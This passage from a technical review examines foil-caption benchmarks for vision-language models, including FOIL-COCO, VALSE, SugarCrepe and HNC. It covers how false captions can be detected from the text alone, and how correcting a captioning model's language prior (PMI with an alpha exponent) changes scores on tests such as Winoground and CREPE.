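The severity of the rule can explain why IC-Wang rejected 61% of the true captions, but not why it rejected only 45% of the foils. A foil replaces just one word of the original caption, so a severe rule should reject a similar proportion of foils, or more if the model detects the false noun. IC-Wang's overall accuracy was 42.21%, and reversing all its verdicts would have raised that to 57.79%.

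One possible cause is that the foils were selected with Neuraltalk, which was used to pick the most probable candidates, while people wrote the true captions without regard to how probable a model would rate them. Neuraltalk and IC-Wang are similar in design and were both trained on COCO's captions. A sentence that scores well with one will therefore often score well with the other, and IC-Wang would replace fewer words in it.

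Selection of this kind can have a large effect. The captioning model in Hodosh and Hockenmaier's tests, which also came from the Neuraltalk software, chose the true caption over a random replacement 85.2% of the time. FOIL-COCO kept about one candidate in eleven. If a true caption had an 85.2% chance of beating each of eleven candidates, independently, it would beat all of them only 17% of the time:

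0.852¹¹ ≈ 0.17

The chances aren't independent in practice, because a very probable true caption scores above most of its false candidates and an unusual one scores below many, so the real figure would be higher. The two datasets also differ in their captions and replacements. But a model that usually scores the true caption above a false one can still score it below the highest-scoring of many false captions. Shekhar and colleagues don't report how often Neuraltalk gave the chosen foil a higher probability than the true caption.

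Selection can't be the whole explanation, as their follow-up shows. In *Vision and Language Integration*, Shekhar, Pezzelle and colleagues tested the same systems on captions with a false verb, adjective, adverb or preposition. They left out the Neuraltalk step for these foils because it would have made the dataset too small. If selection were the main reason that IC-Wang accepted false nouns, the model should have rejected more of these unselected foils, but it rejected fewer for all four kinds of word.

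| Word changed | Foils rejected by IC-Wang | Foils rejected by Blind (no image) |
|---|---|---|
| Noun (selected with Neuraltalk) | 43.32% | 23.18% |
| Adverb | 23.87% | 18.73% |
| Preposition | 21.43% | 54.32% |
| Verb | 13.98% | 57.11% |
| Adjective | 4.3% | 76.99% |

The adjective result is also hard to reconcile with the judging rule. One of these foils changed "a narrow room" to "a broad room", which is false and slightly odd English. IC-Wang accepted 95.7% of the adjective foils, so in nearly all of them every word beat its rival. In a ten-word caption, each word would have to do so more than 99 times in 100. Yet the same model, under the same rule, had rejected most of FOIL-COCO's true captions, which contain much the same vocabulary.

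Shekhar and colleagues don't explain this, and neither a strict rule nor hard foils would produce it. The problem may be in how the adapted model computes its probabilities or in some detail of the rule that the papers leave out. Until someone reproduces these scores, they are weak evidence about whether IC-Wang noticed a wrong noun. Making the model choose between each true caption and its foil would have removed the need for the judging rule, but neither paper reports such a test.

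### Finding the false noun and naming the right one

In the other two tasks, pointing to the foil word and correcting it, the caption is already known to be false, so a system can't fail by accepting every caption or rejecting too many.

| System | Pointing, among nouns | Pointing, among all content words | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 23.25% | 15.87% | 1.38% |
| LSTM + norm I | 26.32% | 24.25% | 4.7% |
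| HieCoAtt | 38.79% | 33.69% | 4.21% |
| IC-Wang | 27.59% | 23.32% | 22.16% |
| People, majority of three | not reported | 97.00% | not tested |

To point to the wrong word, IC-Wang used the same rival captions as before, but the original caption no longer had to beat all of them. Shekhar and colleagues took the word whose replacement gave the most probable caption. Even under this much gentler rule, IC-Wang did only about four points better than chance among nouns, so its poor results in the first task can't be entirely due to the requirement that the caption beat every rival. The gentler rule also has a weakness, since replacing a rare but true word may raise the probability most.

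The question-answering models needed a different method. Shekhar and colleagues hid parts of the caption in turn and measured how much the probability of the model's verdict changed. The word with the most influence counted as the model's choice of foil word. But a word can also strongly influence a verdict of "true", so a correct choice doesn't show that the model had detected a mistake. LSTM + norm I accepted every caption in which "scissors" had replaced "drier", yet picked "scissors" as the foil word in all of them. When "giraffe" had replaced "zebra", it rejected fewer than 1% of the captions but picked "giraffe" in 89%.

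The captioning model, IC-Wang, did clearly best only at correction. It named the right noun 22.16% of the time, 16 times the rate expected by chance, while both question-answering models stayed below 5%. According to Shekhar and colleagues, this is because the question-answering models learned to classify, which suits the first two tasks, while the captioning model learned to produce words, which correction requires.

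The question-answering models' low scores fit this explanation. To correct a caption, they had to try the target words in the gap and pick the one that made the caption most likely to be true. A classifier that accepts 92% of true captions and 65% of foils is poor at telling right nouns from wrong ones, so it has little basis for picking one noun out of 73.

Shekhar and colleagues add that IC-Wang has an advantage over other captioning models here because it uses the words on both sides of the gap, while an ordinary one predicts a word from the earlier words only. But an ordinary model has that limit only when it generates a caption. It can also score a whole sentence, so a tester could put each of the 73 nouns in the gap, compute the probability of each sentence, and choose the noun that gives the highest. The words after the gap would then affect the choice too.

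Shekhar and colleagues didn't run a text-only baseline on correction, so the share of the 22.16% that came from the photograph is unknown. If a caption has a man riding something on a wave, a model can guess "surfboard" from the sentence alone. In the follow-up, IC-Wang named the right verb 9.1% of the time, against a chance level of 0.22%, but the right adjective only 1.61% of the time, below the chance level of 2.04%. Its success with nouns shows that it had learned which objects belong in which captions, and it may also have recognised some of them in the image.

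### Which false nouns the question-answering models missed

Shekhar and colleagues looked for patterns in the mistakes of LSTM + norm I and HieCoAtt, the two most accurate systems in single judgement. They fitted a statistical model that uses four properties of the caption to predict whether a system will answer wrongly. The model allows for some pairs of nouns and some supercategories being harder than others.

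The first property was how similar the target word and the foil word were in meaning, measured by comparing the contexts in which the two words usually appear. Both systems made more mistakes when the nouns were similar. This would be expected if they matched words to images only vaguely, since "cat" and "dog" would then fit mostly the same photographs.

The next two properties were how often the target word and the foil word occur in FOIL-COCO's captions. Mistakes became more common as either frequency rose. Shekhar and colleagues suggest that the systems were biased towards common objects and tended to find them in images where they were absent. This would explain the effect of the foil word's frequency, but the effect of the target word's frequency is harder to explain because the foil caption doesn't contain that word.

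The fourth property was caption length. Longer captions were reliably harder for HieCoAtt, but the effect was less clear for LSTM + norm I. In a separate analysis, the foil word's position in the sentence made no difference.

The systems rejected fewer than half of the foils in each of the 11 supercategories. LSTM + norm I did best on accessories, at 49.53%, and HieCoAtt did best on kitchen objects, at 45.34%. Food was among the hardest large groups, and they rejected 22.00% and 26.59% of its foils, respectively. Their lowest scores, 2.80% and 0.93%, were for outdoor objects, but that group has only 107 test captions and two nouns.

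Results for individual swaps varied far more, from 0% to 100%. These are some of the easiest and hardest:

| System | Swap (target word to foil word) | Foils rejected |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM + norm I | racket to glove | 100% |
| LSTM + norm I | couch to toilet | 97.11% |
| LSTM + norm I | zebra to giraffe | 0.43% |
| LSTM + norm I | bus to airplane | 0.35% |
| LSTM + norm I | bicycle to airplane | 0% |
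| HieCoAtt | snowboard to glove | 100% |
| HieCoAtt | tie to handbag | 100% |
| HieCoAtt | handbag to tie | 0% |
| HieCoAtt | train to airplane | 0% |

Many of the swaps the systems missed would be obvious to a person. For example, someone looking at a photograph of a bicycle would probably reject a caption that calls it an airplane, but LSTM + norm I classified all of these captions as correct.

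HieCoAtt rejected every caption in which "handbag" had replaced "tie", and accepted every caption in which "tie" had replaced "handbag". If it could tell the two objects apart and was comparing the noun with the photograph, it should have caught at least some mistakes in both directions. The pattern makes more sense if the word "handbag" led it to reject a caption and the word "tie" led it to accept one, whatever the image showed. Similarly, both systems missed several swaps that introduced "airplane" and caught those that introduced "glove".

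## Can the false caption be spotted without the image?

Madhyastha and colleagues scored 89.33% on FOIL-COCO without using the image. Shekhar and colleagues had described the dataset as having "minimal language bias", and their own text-only baseline, a more complex program, scored 55.62%, which seemed to support this description.

Their program treats each caption as a bag of words, a record of which words it contains that ignores their order. "A dog chases a man" and "a man chases a dog" therefore look identical to it. A small neural network learned from FOIL-COCO's training captions to sort these bags into true and false. Madhyastha and colleagues also trained an LSTM, the type of network behind the original baseline, which does take word order into account. They then gave both classifiers different kinds of information about the photograph:

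| Information given to the classifier | Bag of words | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Caption only | 89.33% | 85.07% |
| Caption and general image features | 88.42% | 87.45% |
| Caption and objects found by a detector | 95.14% | 85.99% |
| Caption and COCO's own object labels | 96.45% | 87.38% |

The general image features are a list of numbers from a network trained to recognise what is in photographs. Adding them slightly lowered the bag-of-words classifier's accuracy and raised the LSTM's by about two percentage points. The photograph without the caption gave only chance accuracy (50.01% and 50.04%), because each true caption of a photograph has a matching foil.

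### What this means for the early failures

The LSTM with general image features is essentially the CNN+LSTM system that scored 61.07% in the original tests. Better use of the photograph can't explain most of its improvement to 87.45%, since the LSTM reached 85.07% without the image.

If the wording alone was enough for 89%, the systems that scored low in 2017 had also failed to learn a cue much easier than the mismatch between caption and image. They may have been poorly trained, in which case their scores are weak evidence of what their design can do with an image. Shekhar and colleagues took the low scores as a sign that the systems' representations of language and images were too coarse to reveal a mismatch.

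Another possibility is that the two groups used different data. Madhyastha and colleagues counted 153,229 foils for training and 75,278 for testing, about a quarter fewer than Shekhar and colleagues reported. They give the dataset's public website as their source but don't explain the difference. If the public files differed from those used in the 2017 paper, each text-only score could be correct for the version it was measured on.

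Shekhar and colleagues acknowledged the bias in private correspondence and were working on a fix, according to a footnote by Madhyastha and colleagues.

### How a single noun gives the answer away

Suppose "bird" is the false noun in 900 captions and a true noun in 100. A model that rejects every caption containing "bird" is right about 90% of these captions, without using the photograph or the rest of the sentence.

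Such an imbalance can arise even though the dataset has exactly one foil for each true caption. Imagine a group with only two nouns, in which "dog" is the target word in 900 captions and "bird" in 100. The program must turn the 900 dogs into birds and the 100 birds into dogs:

| Noun | True captions | Foil captions | Best guess | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 900 | 100 | true | 900 of 1,000 |
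| bird | 100 | 900 | false | 900 of 1,000 |

Rare nouns end up in far more false captions than true ones because a noun can't replace itself. The word being replaced is often a common noun, so other nouns have to take its place.

Larger groups have the same problem. Suppose there are ten animals and 1,000 true captions, and each swap is equally likely to use any of the other nine animals. If "dog" is the target word in 400 captions, it becomes the foil word in about 67, so a caption with "dog" in that position is true 86% of the time. If "bear" is the target word in 20, it becomes the foil word in about 109, so a caption with "bear" in that position is false 84% of the time. The real counts in FOIL-COCO will differ because Neuraltalk selected the most probable candidate instead of choosing evenly. But none of the four steps made nouns equally common in true and false captions.

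This kind of imbalance could explain why, in the original tests, HieCoAtt seemed to reject captions with "handbag" and accept captions with "tie" regardless of the photograph.

Madhyastha and colleagues used LIME to find out which words their bag-of-words classifier relied on. LIME removes words from a caption and measures how the classifier's answer changes. The foil word was the most influential word in 96.56% of cases. In one of their examples, the classifier correctly rejected "person on ball on sidewalk passing newspaper boxes" mainly because of "ball".

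A classifier that saw no image put the most weight on the foil word almost as often as people marked it, although the two rates were measured differently. A model may therefore be able to point to the foil word without using the image, just as it may when judging whether a single caption is correct.

### Why new word pairs at test time did not help

Shekhar and colleagues tried to prevent shortcuts of this kind by using different swaps for training and testing. If "bird" replaced "cat" in training, it couldn't replace "cat" in the test, but it could still replace "dog". A model that had learned to label captions containing "bird" as false would catch the new false caption as easily as the old ones.

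The training and test swaps used almost all the same foil words. There were 70 different foil words in training and 71 in the test, out of a vocabulary of 73, so at least 68 (70 + 71 − 73) must have appeared in both.

Splitting the pairs protects against a model that memorises which noun replaces which. But a model in the single-judgement task sees only one caption, so it never sees the original noun next to its replacement. It can sometimes guess the original from the context, as in "a man riding a wave on a snowboard", but how often each noun appears in true and false captions is a much simpler cue, and the split doesn't remove it.

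Two other designs would have been safer. The researchers could have reserved some nouns for the test, so that no model could learn in training how often those nouns were false, or they could have selected captions so that each noun was true as often as it was false. The second method would discard data, leaving only a fifth of the original 2,000 captions in the two-noun example above (100 true and 100 false for each noun).

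### Comparing the caption with a list of objects

Madhyastha and colleagues' highest score without COCO's own labels was 95.14%. Their classifier combined a bag of words with the number of objects of each kind that YOLO, an object detector trained on COCO's 80 kinds of object, found in the photograph. Human raters scored lower, at 92.89%, though they judged only a small sample of the captions.

Because of FOIL-COCO's label check, a caption that names an object missing from the list is probably false. The program used COCO's own labels for that check, and those same labels gave 96.45%. A detector trained on COCO also has almost the same vocabulary as the test.

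Unlike the text-only result, this score depends on the photograph. Adding a list of detected objects reduced the bag-of-words classifier's errors from 10.67% to 4.86% of captions. But the list contains no positions, actions or relations, so FOIL-COCO mostly tests whether a model can tell that a common object is missing.

Ferreira, Meneghetti and Santos (2020), in *CAPTION*, turned the same comparison into an explicit procedure. Their system, also called CAPTION, extracts the nouns from the sentence and runs an object detector on the photograph. It then translates both lists into a common vocabulary, so that "woman" matches the detector's label "person". For the caption "A man on a bicycle rides towards a dog", with a bird in the photograph, it would work as follows:

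1. The nouns in the caption are person, bicycle and dog.
2. The objects in the photograph are person, bicycle and bird.
3. "Dog" is in the caption but not in the photograph, and "bird" is in the photograph but not in the caption.
4. The two words are close in meaning, so the system calls the caption false and suggests "bird" as the correction.

The last step stops the system from rejecting every noun that the detector doesn't know. For example, the system accepts "sidewalk" unless the caption leaves out a similar object.

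Ferreira and colleagues describe the results as similar to human performance in some cases. The procedure compares two lists and doesn't learn from foils, so it can't exploit the fact that some nouns are usually false. They also point out that it would miss a false caption that mentions only objects in the image, such as "the man is riding a bicycle" for a photograph of a man on a motorcycle and a woman walking with a bicycle. FOIL-COCO's label check removes this kind of foil.

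### Text-only models that never trained on foils

Even if each noun appeared equally often in true and false captions, a false caption could still be spotted without the image when it is less plausible than the true one. For example, a person on a ball is less plausible than a person on a skateboard. Parcalabescu and colleagues call this plausibility bias, and they call the imbalance in nouns distributional bias.

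They measured the second with GPT-1 and GPT-2, language models from 2018 and 2019 trained on ordinary English text. For each pair of captions, they chose the one with the lower perplexity, which falls as the average probability of the words rises. On items from FOIL-COCO, GPT-1 was right 77.5% of the time and GPT-2 80.7%. Neither model had been trained to detect foils, so neither could have learned which nouns the program tended to insert.

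To keep FOIL-COCO's false captions plausible, the final step used Neuraltalk to pick the most probable candidate from a short list of nouns. That candidate can still be less natural than what a person wrote about a real scene. Even if Shekhar and colleagues fixed the bias they had acknowledged, the false captions in the items that Parcalabescu and colleagues used three years later could still often be spotted without the image.

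CLIP did best of the five models with access to the image, at 88.8%, only about eight points above GPT-2. CLIP has no direct measure of how probable a sentence is, so it may have got most of its answers by recognising the objects. The eight-point difference therefore doesn't measure how much CLIP used the photograph.

### Matching frequencies and checking the foils

For VALSE, their own set of foils, Parcalabescu and colleagues tried to remove both clues. They kept word frequencies roughly equal in true captions and foils. Where a random replacement might sound odd, they used a language model to suggest words that suited the sentence. Among foils that changed a preposition or switched between singular and plural, they discarded those with low grammar scores.

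Two more checks made sure the foils were false. The first used an inference model, which predicts whether one sentence follows from another. If the true caption is "A mother scolds her son", the foil "A mother talks to her son" follows from it, so it is also true and can't serve as a foil. "A mother encourages her son" contradicts the caption and makes a good foil. "A mother camps with her son" does neither, so only the photograph can show whether it is true.

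This filter worked well for prepositions but badly for verbs. When the inference model labelled a caption with a new verb as following from the original, it was wrong in as many as 97.1% of the cases that Parcalabescu and colleagues checked. They therefore dropped the filter for verbs and relied on people.

Finally, three people looked at every photograph with its two captions, without knowing which was the original. They could choose either caption, both, neither, or "I cannot tell". A pair stayed in the set only if at least two of the three chose the true caption and rejected the foil, and 87.7% of pairs passed.

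Human checking makes the answers reliable, but it doesn't prevent a text-only model from finding them. A caption in which a ball throws a tennis player would pass easily, because everyone agrees that it is false. GPT-2's results show how much of the leak remained after all these steps:

| What differs between the captions | GPT-2 (no image) | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Singular or plural | 51.9% | 56.2% |
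| Number, balanced set | 51.6% | 62.1% |
| Verb | 66.8% | 75.6% |
| Spatial preposition | 75.0% | 64.3% |
| Who does what to whom | 76.9% | 68.6% |
| Noun (FOIL-COCO) | 80.7% | 88.8% |

The text-only model was close to chance where a fixed rule changed a number or a plural, but it beat CLIP on prepositions and on who does what to whom. VALSE has no noun swaps of its own, so these results don't show how well the same precautions would have worked for nouns.

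### Removing pairs until the scores balance

False captions in some newer benchmarks can also be spotted without the image. In *SUGARCREPE*, Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) examined three benchmarks that use false captions to test whether models understand how the parts of a scene fit together. They scored the captions with two text-only models: Vera, which estimates whether a statement is plausible, and a grammar checker. On nine of the ten tasks, picking the caption that one of these models scored higher beat the best of 17 versions of CLIP. The false captions included "The grass is eating the horse" and "Empty zebras".

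Their replacement, SugarCrepe, has 7,512 pairs of captions for COCO photographs, and 1,652 of the false captions replace an object. ChatGPT wrote the false captions, with instructions to keep them fluent and sensible, and people removed those that were true of the photograph. Hsieh and colleagues then added a third step that balances the two text-only scores, in case the first two steps hadn't removed the leak.

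For every pair, they subtracted the false caption's score from the true caption's:

- plausibility gap = Vera(true caption) − Vera(false caption)
- grammar gap = Grammar(true caption) − Grammar(false caption)

Each pair becomes a point on a square, with the plausibility gap on one axis and the grammar gap on the other. Hsieh and colleagues divided the square into a grid and matched each cell with the one opposite it through the centre. If the cell around (+0.3, +0.1) had 80 pairs and the cell around (−0.3, −0.1) had 30, they kept all 30 and a random 30 of the 80. For every pair in which the true caption is more plausible by a certain amount, there is now another in which the false caption is more plausible by about the same amount. Choosing the caption with the higher plausibility or grammar score is therefore right about half the time.

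The guarantee covers only these two scores. A cue that neither Vera nor the grammar checker measures can survive the balancing.

### Why 44.4% is also a bias

*Whispers from the Neighbors* (Vo, Shoer and Penamakuri, 2026) tested SugarCrepe with a larger version of GPT-2 and no images. The method was to choose the caption with the higher average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word), which was the true caption in only 44.4% of pairs. On one of the older benchmarks, where the false captions reorder the words of the true one, the same method scored 97–98%, even though there were five captions to choose from.

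GPT-2's score of 44.4% on SugarCrepe is below 50%, but it still shows that the wording leaks information about which caption is false. If the wording carried no information, the score would be close to 50%, and with about 7,500 pairs, chance would seldom move it by more than about one point. GPT-2 assigns the false caption a higher probability in 55.6% of pairs, so anyone who knows this can choose the less probable caption and be right 55.6% of the time without an image.

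A language prior like GPT-2's helps a model on FOIL-COCO, where the wording gives clues to the right answer. On SugarCrepe, it makes the model more likely to choose the false caption, so the model's score could understate how much it uses the image.

Part of this bias may come from the scoring method. In 2,754 of SugarCrepe's pairs, more than a third, the false caption adds something to the true one, such as a robot toy beside a teddy bear and a stuffed fish. Adding words nearly always lowers a sentence's total probability, but it can raise the average per token if they are easy to predict. Comparing total probabilities would favour the shorter, true captions in those pairs and would probably raise GPT-2's score. A text-only result therefore applies only to the model and scoring rule used.

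Vo and colleagues ran another text-only test, in which they compared both captions with human captions of an unrelated photograph and chose the more similar one. This method picked the true caption 63.1% of the time on average. One possible reason is that people wrote SugarCrepe's true captions and ChatGPT wrote the false ones, so the true captions resemble other human captions in style. GPT-2's below-chance score did not reveal this cue.

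### Two other ways to check for a leak

While developing their rules for making false captions, Dönmez, Tilli and colleagues (2026), in *HNC*, tested each change by training the language model BERT to separate true captions from false ones without the image. High accuracy meant that the text alone gave away the false captions, so the rules needed more work. One early version produced captions about purple dogs, because it gave an object any colour that occurred elsewhere in the photograph. Although the paper is dated 2026, the work belongs to roughly the same period as SugarCrepe, and the newest model it tests, BLIP, is from 2022.

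For replaced objects, BERT's accuracy was about 66% with loose rules and 58% with strict ones. Because BERT is trained on the captions, it can detect nouns that are usually false as well as sentences that sound odd. A GPT-2 that hasn't been trained on the captions can detect only the odd-sounding sentences.

HNC's foils also can't be detected from just a list of the objects in the image. Dönmez and colleagues took each replacement from the same photograph, using a record of its objects and how they relate. In one example, the jars are to the left of the white door, and the false caption puts them to the left of the table, which is also in the picture. Choosing replacements this way increases the risk that the caption is accidentally true, since the jars might be to the left of both. A program therefore checks the positions of the objects before it accepts a foil.

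In *Diagnosing the Sources of Compositional Failure in Vision-Language Models*, Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues (2026) had too many captions to repeat SugarCrepe's three steps, so they used GPT-4o mini to suggest replacements and checked the results with GPT-2. Each true caption had four foils, and they compared its perplexity with that of the closest foil. Their measure runs from 0, when the two sets of perplexities overlap completely, to 1, when every true caption has a lower perplexity than every foil. For replaced objects, it was between 0.062 and 0.099, which they call negligible.

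They argue that this is the worst case for the benchmark, because a text-only model has to rank the true caption above all four foils, including the closest. But the measure compares all the true captions with all the foils, while a model compares only captions of the same photograph. Suppose 100 true captions have perplexities of 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 1,000, and the closest foil is always one point higher. The two sets overlap almost completely, so the measure would be only 0.01, even though a model that always chose the caption with the lower perplexity would be right every time.

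The same difference separated single judgement from forced choice for models with an image. Gandhi and colleagues chose this measure over a text-only forced choice, so their audit doesn't show how often GPT-2 would pick the true caption. They also set aside the results for very short captions, such as "There is a sofa in the image", because the frequency of the noun largely determines their perplexity. A text-only model could still use that frequency.

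### What a high score can prove

When a test can be answered partly from the captions alone, a high score is harder to interpret than a low one. A model that scores 89% on FOIL-COCO after training on its captions may have recognised the objects in the photographs, or it may have learned which nouns are usually false. If it scores 55%, it has failed to use either the image or the wording to answer correctly.

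Dönmez and colleagues also tested each model with the image data replaced by zeros, as a text-only baseline. They found that false numbers were still easier to catch than they should have been, because a living room usually has one sofa, so a caption that mentions several is suspicious whatever the photograph shows.

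## What does a captioning model's probability for a caption measure?

A captioning model's probability for a caption depends on what the photograph shows and on how ordinary the sentence is. In a forced choice, the true caption can get the higher probability for either reason. IC-Wang's judging rule also compared raw probabilities, so it had the same weakness. A tester can use simple arithmetic to estimate how much of the difference comes from the image.

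### What remains when one noun changes

Suppose a photograph shows a cat chasing a ball on a beach, and the foil caption calls the cat a dog. The words before the changed noun have the same log-probabilities in both captions, so they cancel when the tester subtracts one score from the other:

log P(true | image) − log P(foil | image) = noun term + later-word term

- The noun term is the log-probability of "cat" at that point minus the log-probability of "dog".
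- The later-word term adds up the same difference for each word that follows, because the model predicts those words after reading "cat" in one caption and "dog" in the other.

With invented numbers, the two captions might score as follows:

| Word | "A cat on a beach chases a ball" (true) | "A dog on a beach chases a ball" (foil) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| cat / dog | −1.5 | −2.3 | +0.8 |
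| on, a, a (together) | −2.3 | −2.3 | 0 |
| beach | −2.6 | −1.9 | −0.7 |
| chases | −3.4 | −3.0 | −0.4 |
| ball | −1.6 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| Total | −11.9 | −10.9 | −1.0 |

At the noun itself, the model gives the correct word, "cat", a higher probability than "dog". But the words about beaches, chasing and balls are more probable with "dog", and these small differences add up to more than the noun's advantage, so the foil gets the higher probability overall.

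The later-word term is small if the model relies on the photograph to predict those words, because "beach" is then probable after either animal. The term is larger if the model relies mostly on the preceding text.

The noun's position matters too. Tschannen, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Image Captioners Are Scalable Vision Learners Too*, suggest that the image helps a captioning model most with the first few words, because the model can predict later words increasingly well from the earlier ones. A noun at the end of a caption has almost no words after it whose probabilities it could change, but the model has a whole sentence from which to guess it.

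The cancellation fails if the scoring program averages over tokens. Lin and colleagues define the score as a product, but their program takes the average log-probability per token, which avoids penalizing long captions for their length. If both captions have the same number of tokens, the average and the total rank them identically. Suppose instead that the true caption has 10 tokens and a total of −20.0, while the foil has 11 tokens, because the program splits its noun into two, and a total of −21.0. The true caption has the higher total, but the foil has the higher average (−1.91 against −2.00).

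### Separating the prior from the image

Bayes' rule divides the caption's probability into two parts:

log P(text | image) = log P(text) + log [P(text | image) ÷ P(text)]

The first part is the language prior. The second, called pointwise mutual information (PMI), measures how much the caption's probability changes when the model receives the image. PMI is positive if the image makes the caption more probable and negative if it makes the caption less probable.

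Take the photograph of cyclists approaching a bird, with a foil caption about a dog. Suppose the model assigns these log-probabilities:

| | True caption (bird) | Foil caption (dog) |
|---|---|---|
| With the image | −20.0 | −19.5 |
| Without the image | −27.0 | −24.5 |
| Difference (PMI) | +7.0 | +5.0 |

The foil is about 12 times as probable as the true caption without the image (e^2.5), but only 1.6 times as probable with it (e^0.5). The image shifted the model's probabilities strongly towards the bird, but not enough to overcome the prior. A forced choice on the raw score counts this pair as a failure, just as it would if the model had not used the image.

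Lin and colleagues correct for the prior by dividing some or all of it out:

corrected score = P(text | image) ÷ P(text)^α

The number α runs from 0, which leaves the raw score unchanged, to 1, which removes the whole prior. In logarithms, the tester subtracts α times the score without the image. For the two captions above:

| α | True caption | Foil caption | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −20.0 | −19.5 | foil |
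| 0.1 | −17.3 | −17.05 | foil |
| 0.2 | −14.6 | −14.6 | tie |
| 0.5 | −6.5 | −7.25 | true |
| 1 | +7.0 | +5.0 | true |

The true caption wins once α exceeds 0.2, which is the foil's lead with the image (0.5) divided by its lead without it (2.5).

The correction can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. Suppose the true caption scores −20.0 with the image and −24.0 without it, and an odd-sounding foil scores −21.0 and −26.5. The true caption has the higher raw score. But the image raised the true caption's score by 4.0 and the foil's by 5.5, so the foil has the higher corrected score for any α above 0.4. In this case, the raw score gave the right answer because of the captions' wording, despite the effect of the image.

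### How much of the prior to remove

Lin and colleagues derive the correction by asking what happens when captions are not equally common in training and in a test. They assume that a white duck looks the same in both, so P(image | text) doesn't change, and only the frequencies of the captions do. They call this a strong assumption. For a single image, with ∝ meaning "proportional to", it gives:

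P_test(text | image) ∝ P(image | text) × P_test(text)

P_test(text | image) ∝ P_train(text | image) × P_test(text) ÷ P_train(text)

If each caption is as common in the test as in training, the two frequencies cancel and the raw score is best. If every caption is equally common in the test, P_test(text) is constant and the tester should divide the raw score by the whole prior. For cases in between, Lin and colleagues assume that the test frequencies are a flattened version of the training frequencies, P_train(text)^(1−α), which produces the formula with α.

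The paper also shows that the formula is equivalent to PMI^k, a known variant of PMI, with k = 1/α. PMI^k raises the joint probability of text and image to the power k before dividing by their separate probabilities. When α is 1, it is ordinary PMI.

For foil captions, the frequency that matters is how often each caption is the true one in its pair. In the earlier example with only two nouns, the caption with "dog" is true in 90% of pairs. If dogs are also nine times as common as birds in the training captions, a model that keeps its full prior will score best. If the designer makes each noun true half the time, the model should discard the prior to score best.

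The α that gives the highest accuracy therefore depends on how the test was built, and it may not be the best α for measuring grounding. The natural choice for measuring grounding is α = 1, because PMI is the change in the caption's log probability due to the image. This choice may lower accuracy on a test whose wording gives away the answers, because it removes points that the model earned without using the image.

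### Estimating the prior with pictures of noise

A captioning model expects an image, so a tester can't simply ask it for P(text). One solution is to score the caption with many training images and take the average:

P(text) ≈ [P(text | image 1) + … + P(text | image n)] ÷ n

Averaging a caption's probability over photographs takes many images, because a given caption is extremely improbable for almost all of them and the few that match it dominate the average. Lin and colleagues found that they could use a few images of random noise instead. These contain nothing to recognise, so the probability the model gives a caption depends on how common that caption is.

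Lin and colleagues compared the two methods on Winoground, where each item has two images and two captions made of the same words in a different order, such as "a person on top of the world" and "the world on top of a person". The text score is the share of items for which the model picks the right caption for both images. The corrected score was 35.95% with three noise images and 32.20% with three training images. With 1,000 training images it was 35.15%, still below the score with three noise images. They chose the best α on the test set for all these figures.

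This comparison measures accuracy when noise stands in for real photographs. It doesn't show that the probabilities a model gives captions when shown noise match their average over real photographs. For large collections, Lin and colleagues got better results by averaging over the test photographs, whose scores they already had.

### When the correction helps

Most of their experiments used BLIP, an open model from 2022 that can both write captions and judge whether a caption matches an image. The table shows its accuracy with noise in place of the image, then with the image for different values of α. ChatGPT wrote the false captions in SugarCrepe's "replace" task, which include changed objects, attributes and relations. The task from VL-CheckList, another benchmark, changes only objects.

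| Test | Chance | Noise only | Raw score (α = 0) | α = 1 | Tuned α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VL-CheckList, objects | 50.0% | 68.2% | 92.6% | 90.4% | 94.4% |
| SugarCrepe, replace | 50.0% | 75.9% | 93.3% | 83.2% | 95.1% |
| CREPE, one part changed | 16.7% | 55.4% | 73.2% | 20.6% | 73.3% |
| ARO, Flickr30K captions reordered | 20.0% | 99.1% | 99.5% | 44.5% | 99.5% |
| Winoground, text score | 25.0% | not applicable | 27.5% | 33.7% | 36.6% |
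| EqBen, text score | 25.0% | not applicable | 9.6% | 19.8% | 19.8% |

On object replacement in VL-CheckList, BLIP's score clearly depends on the image. It scores 92.6% with the photograph and 68.2% with noise in its place. Removing the whole prior lowers the raw score by only about two points, and using a tuned α raises it by about two points.

The result for CREPE is very different. Its false captions include "microwave in a bar, and sink in a kitchen", where the true caption has both in a kitchen. Using its raw score, BLIP picks the true caption out of six 73.2% of the time, and it still reaches 55.4% when noise replaces the image. Without the prior, its accuracy falls to 20.6%, barely above chance. Most of its success seems to come from the captions' wording. On ARO, where the false captions are scrambled sentences, the image adds less than half a percentage point.

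The prior doesn't help a model on Winoground or EqBen, another set of paired images and captions. A model that prefers the same caption for both images in an item gets one of them wrong and earns no points. BLIP's raw score on EqBen was 9.6%, well below the 25% expected from random guessing, so its preference for one caption must often have been stronger than the effect of changing the image. Removing the prior doubled its score but still left it below chance.

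Lin and colleagues conclude that correcting for a caption's prior probability helps when the false captions are realistic and hurts when they are not, and they class SugarCrepe's false captions as realistic. But on SugarCrepe's replace task, removing the whole prior lowered BLIP's accuracy by ten points, and only a tuned, partial correction improved it. BLIP's prior must still have been higher for most of the true captions, as its 75.9% accuracy with noise in place of the images confirms.

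Lin and colleagues also tested three ordinary language models, which did worse, scoring between 48.4% and 58.5% on the same task. One possible reason is that BLIP learned from image captions, so its prior favours sentences in the style of COCO's human-written captions. An audit with a general language model can therefore underestimate how well a captioning model can do without the image.

The correction doesn't fix every weakness. BLIP-2, the successor to BLIP, can score captions with a small network that connects the image to a language model, or with the large language model Flan-T5 itself. On the replace task, the small network reached 93.0% and Flan-T5 82.4%. Tuning α raised Flan-T5's accuracy to 85.7%, so too strong a preference for common sentences explains at most a small part of the difference.

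Lin and colleagues also scored captions with LLaVA-1.5, a chat model from 2023. A chat model's probability for a caption also depends on the text before it. They gave LLaVA its standard system message and no question, and measured the probability of the caption as its reply. Removing the prior raised LLaVA's text score from 36.3% to 44.3% on Winoground and from 25.7% to 42.9% on a sample of EqBen.

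### Captioning and contrastive models trained on the same data

Comparisons between captioning models and contrastive models such as CLIP are usually hard to interpret because the models also differ in size and training data. Tschannen and colleagues removed most of these differences by training both kinds on a billion images with the English text that websites attached to them. Both kinds used image networks of the same size and about the same amount of computing, and training ran for nine billion examples in total.

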